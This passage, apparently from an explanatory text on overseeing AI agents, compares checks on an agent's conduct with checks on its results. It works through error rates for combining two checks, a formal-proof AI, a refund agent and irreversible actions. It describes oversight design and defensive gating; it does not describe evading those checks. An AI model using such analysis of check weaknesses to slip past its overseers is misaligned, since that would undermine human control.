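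5. Which error costs more, accepting a bad run or rejecting a good one? Cooter and Ulen's rule of thumb asks which finding is more accurate, but the cost of each error matters too. Suppose a check on conduct and a check on results each accept 20% of bad runs and reject 10% of good ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Requiring a run to pass both checks reduces the share of bad runs accepted to 4%, but raises the share of good runs rejected to 19%. Accepting a run that passes either check lets through 36% of bad runs and rejects only 1% of good ones. An organisation that mainly fears harm should require both, and one that mainly fears losing good work should accept either. Combining the checks helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

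Measuring results suits an AI that writes formal proofs, because a failed proof does no harm, the checker immediately shows whether a proof is valid, and few people could have said in advance how to find a valid one.

The refund agent needs both kinds of judgment. The shop can compensate a defrauded customer and trace the payment, but it may not hear about the fraud for weeks, and it already knows how to check identities. It should therefore require an identity check for risky requests and use later complaints to learn which requests are risky.

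The hardest case is an irreversible action that nobody knows how to judge. Measuring the harm would come too late, and a judgment of the conduct would be little better than a guess. The developer should withhold permission for such an action until simulations or lower-stakes experience have shown how to take it safely.
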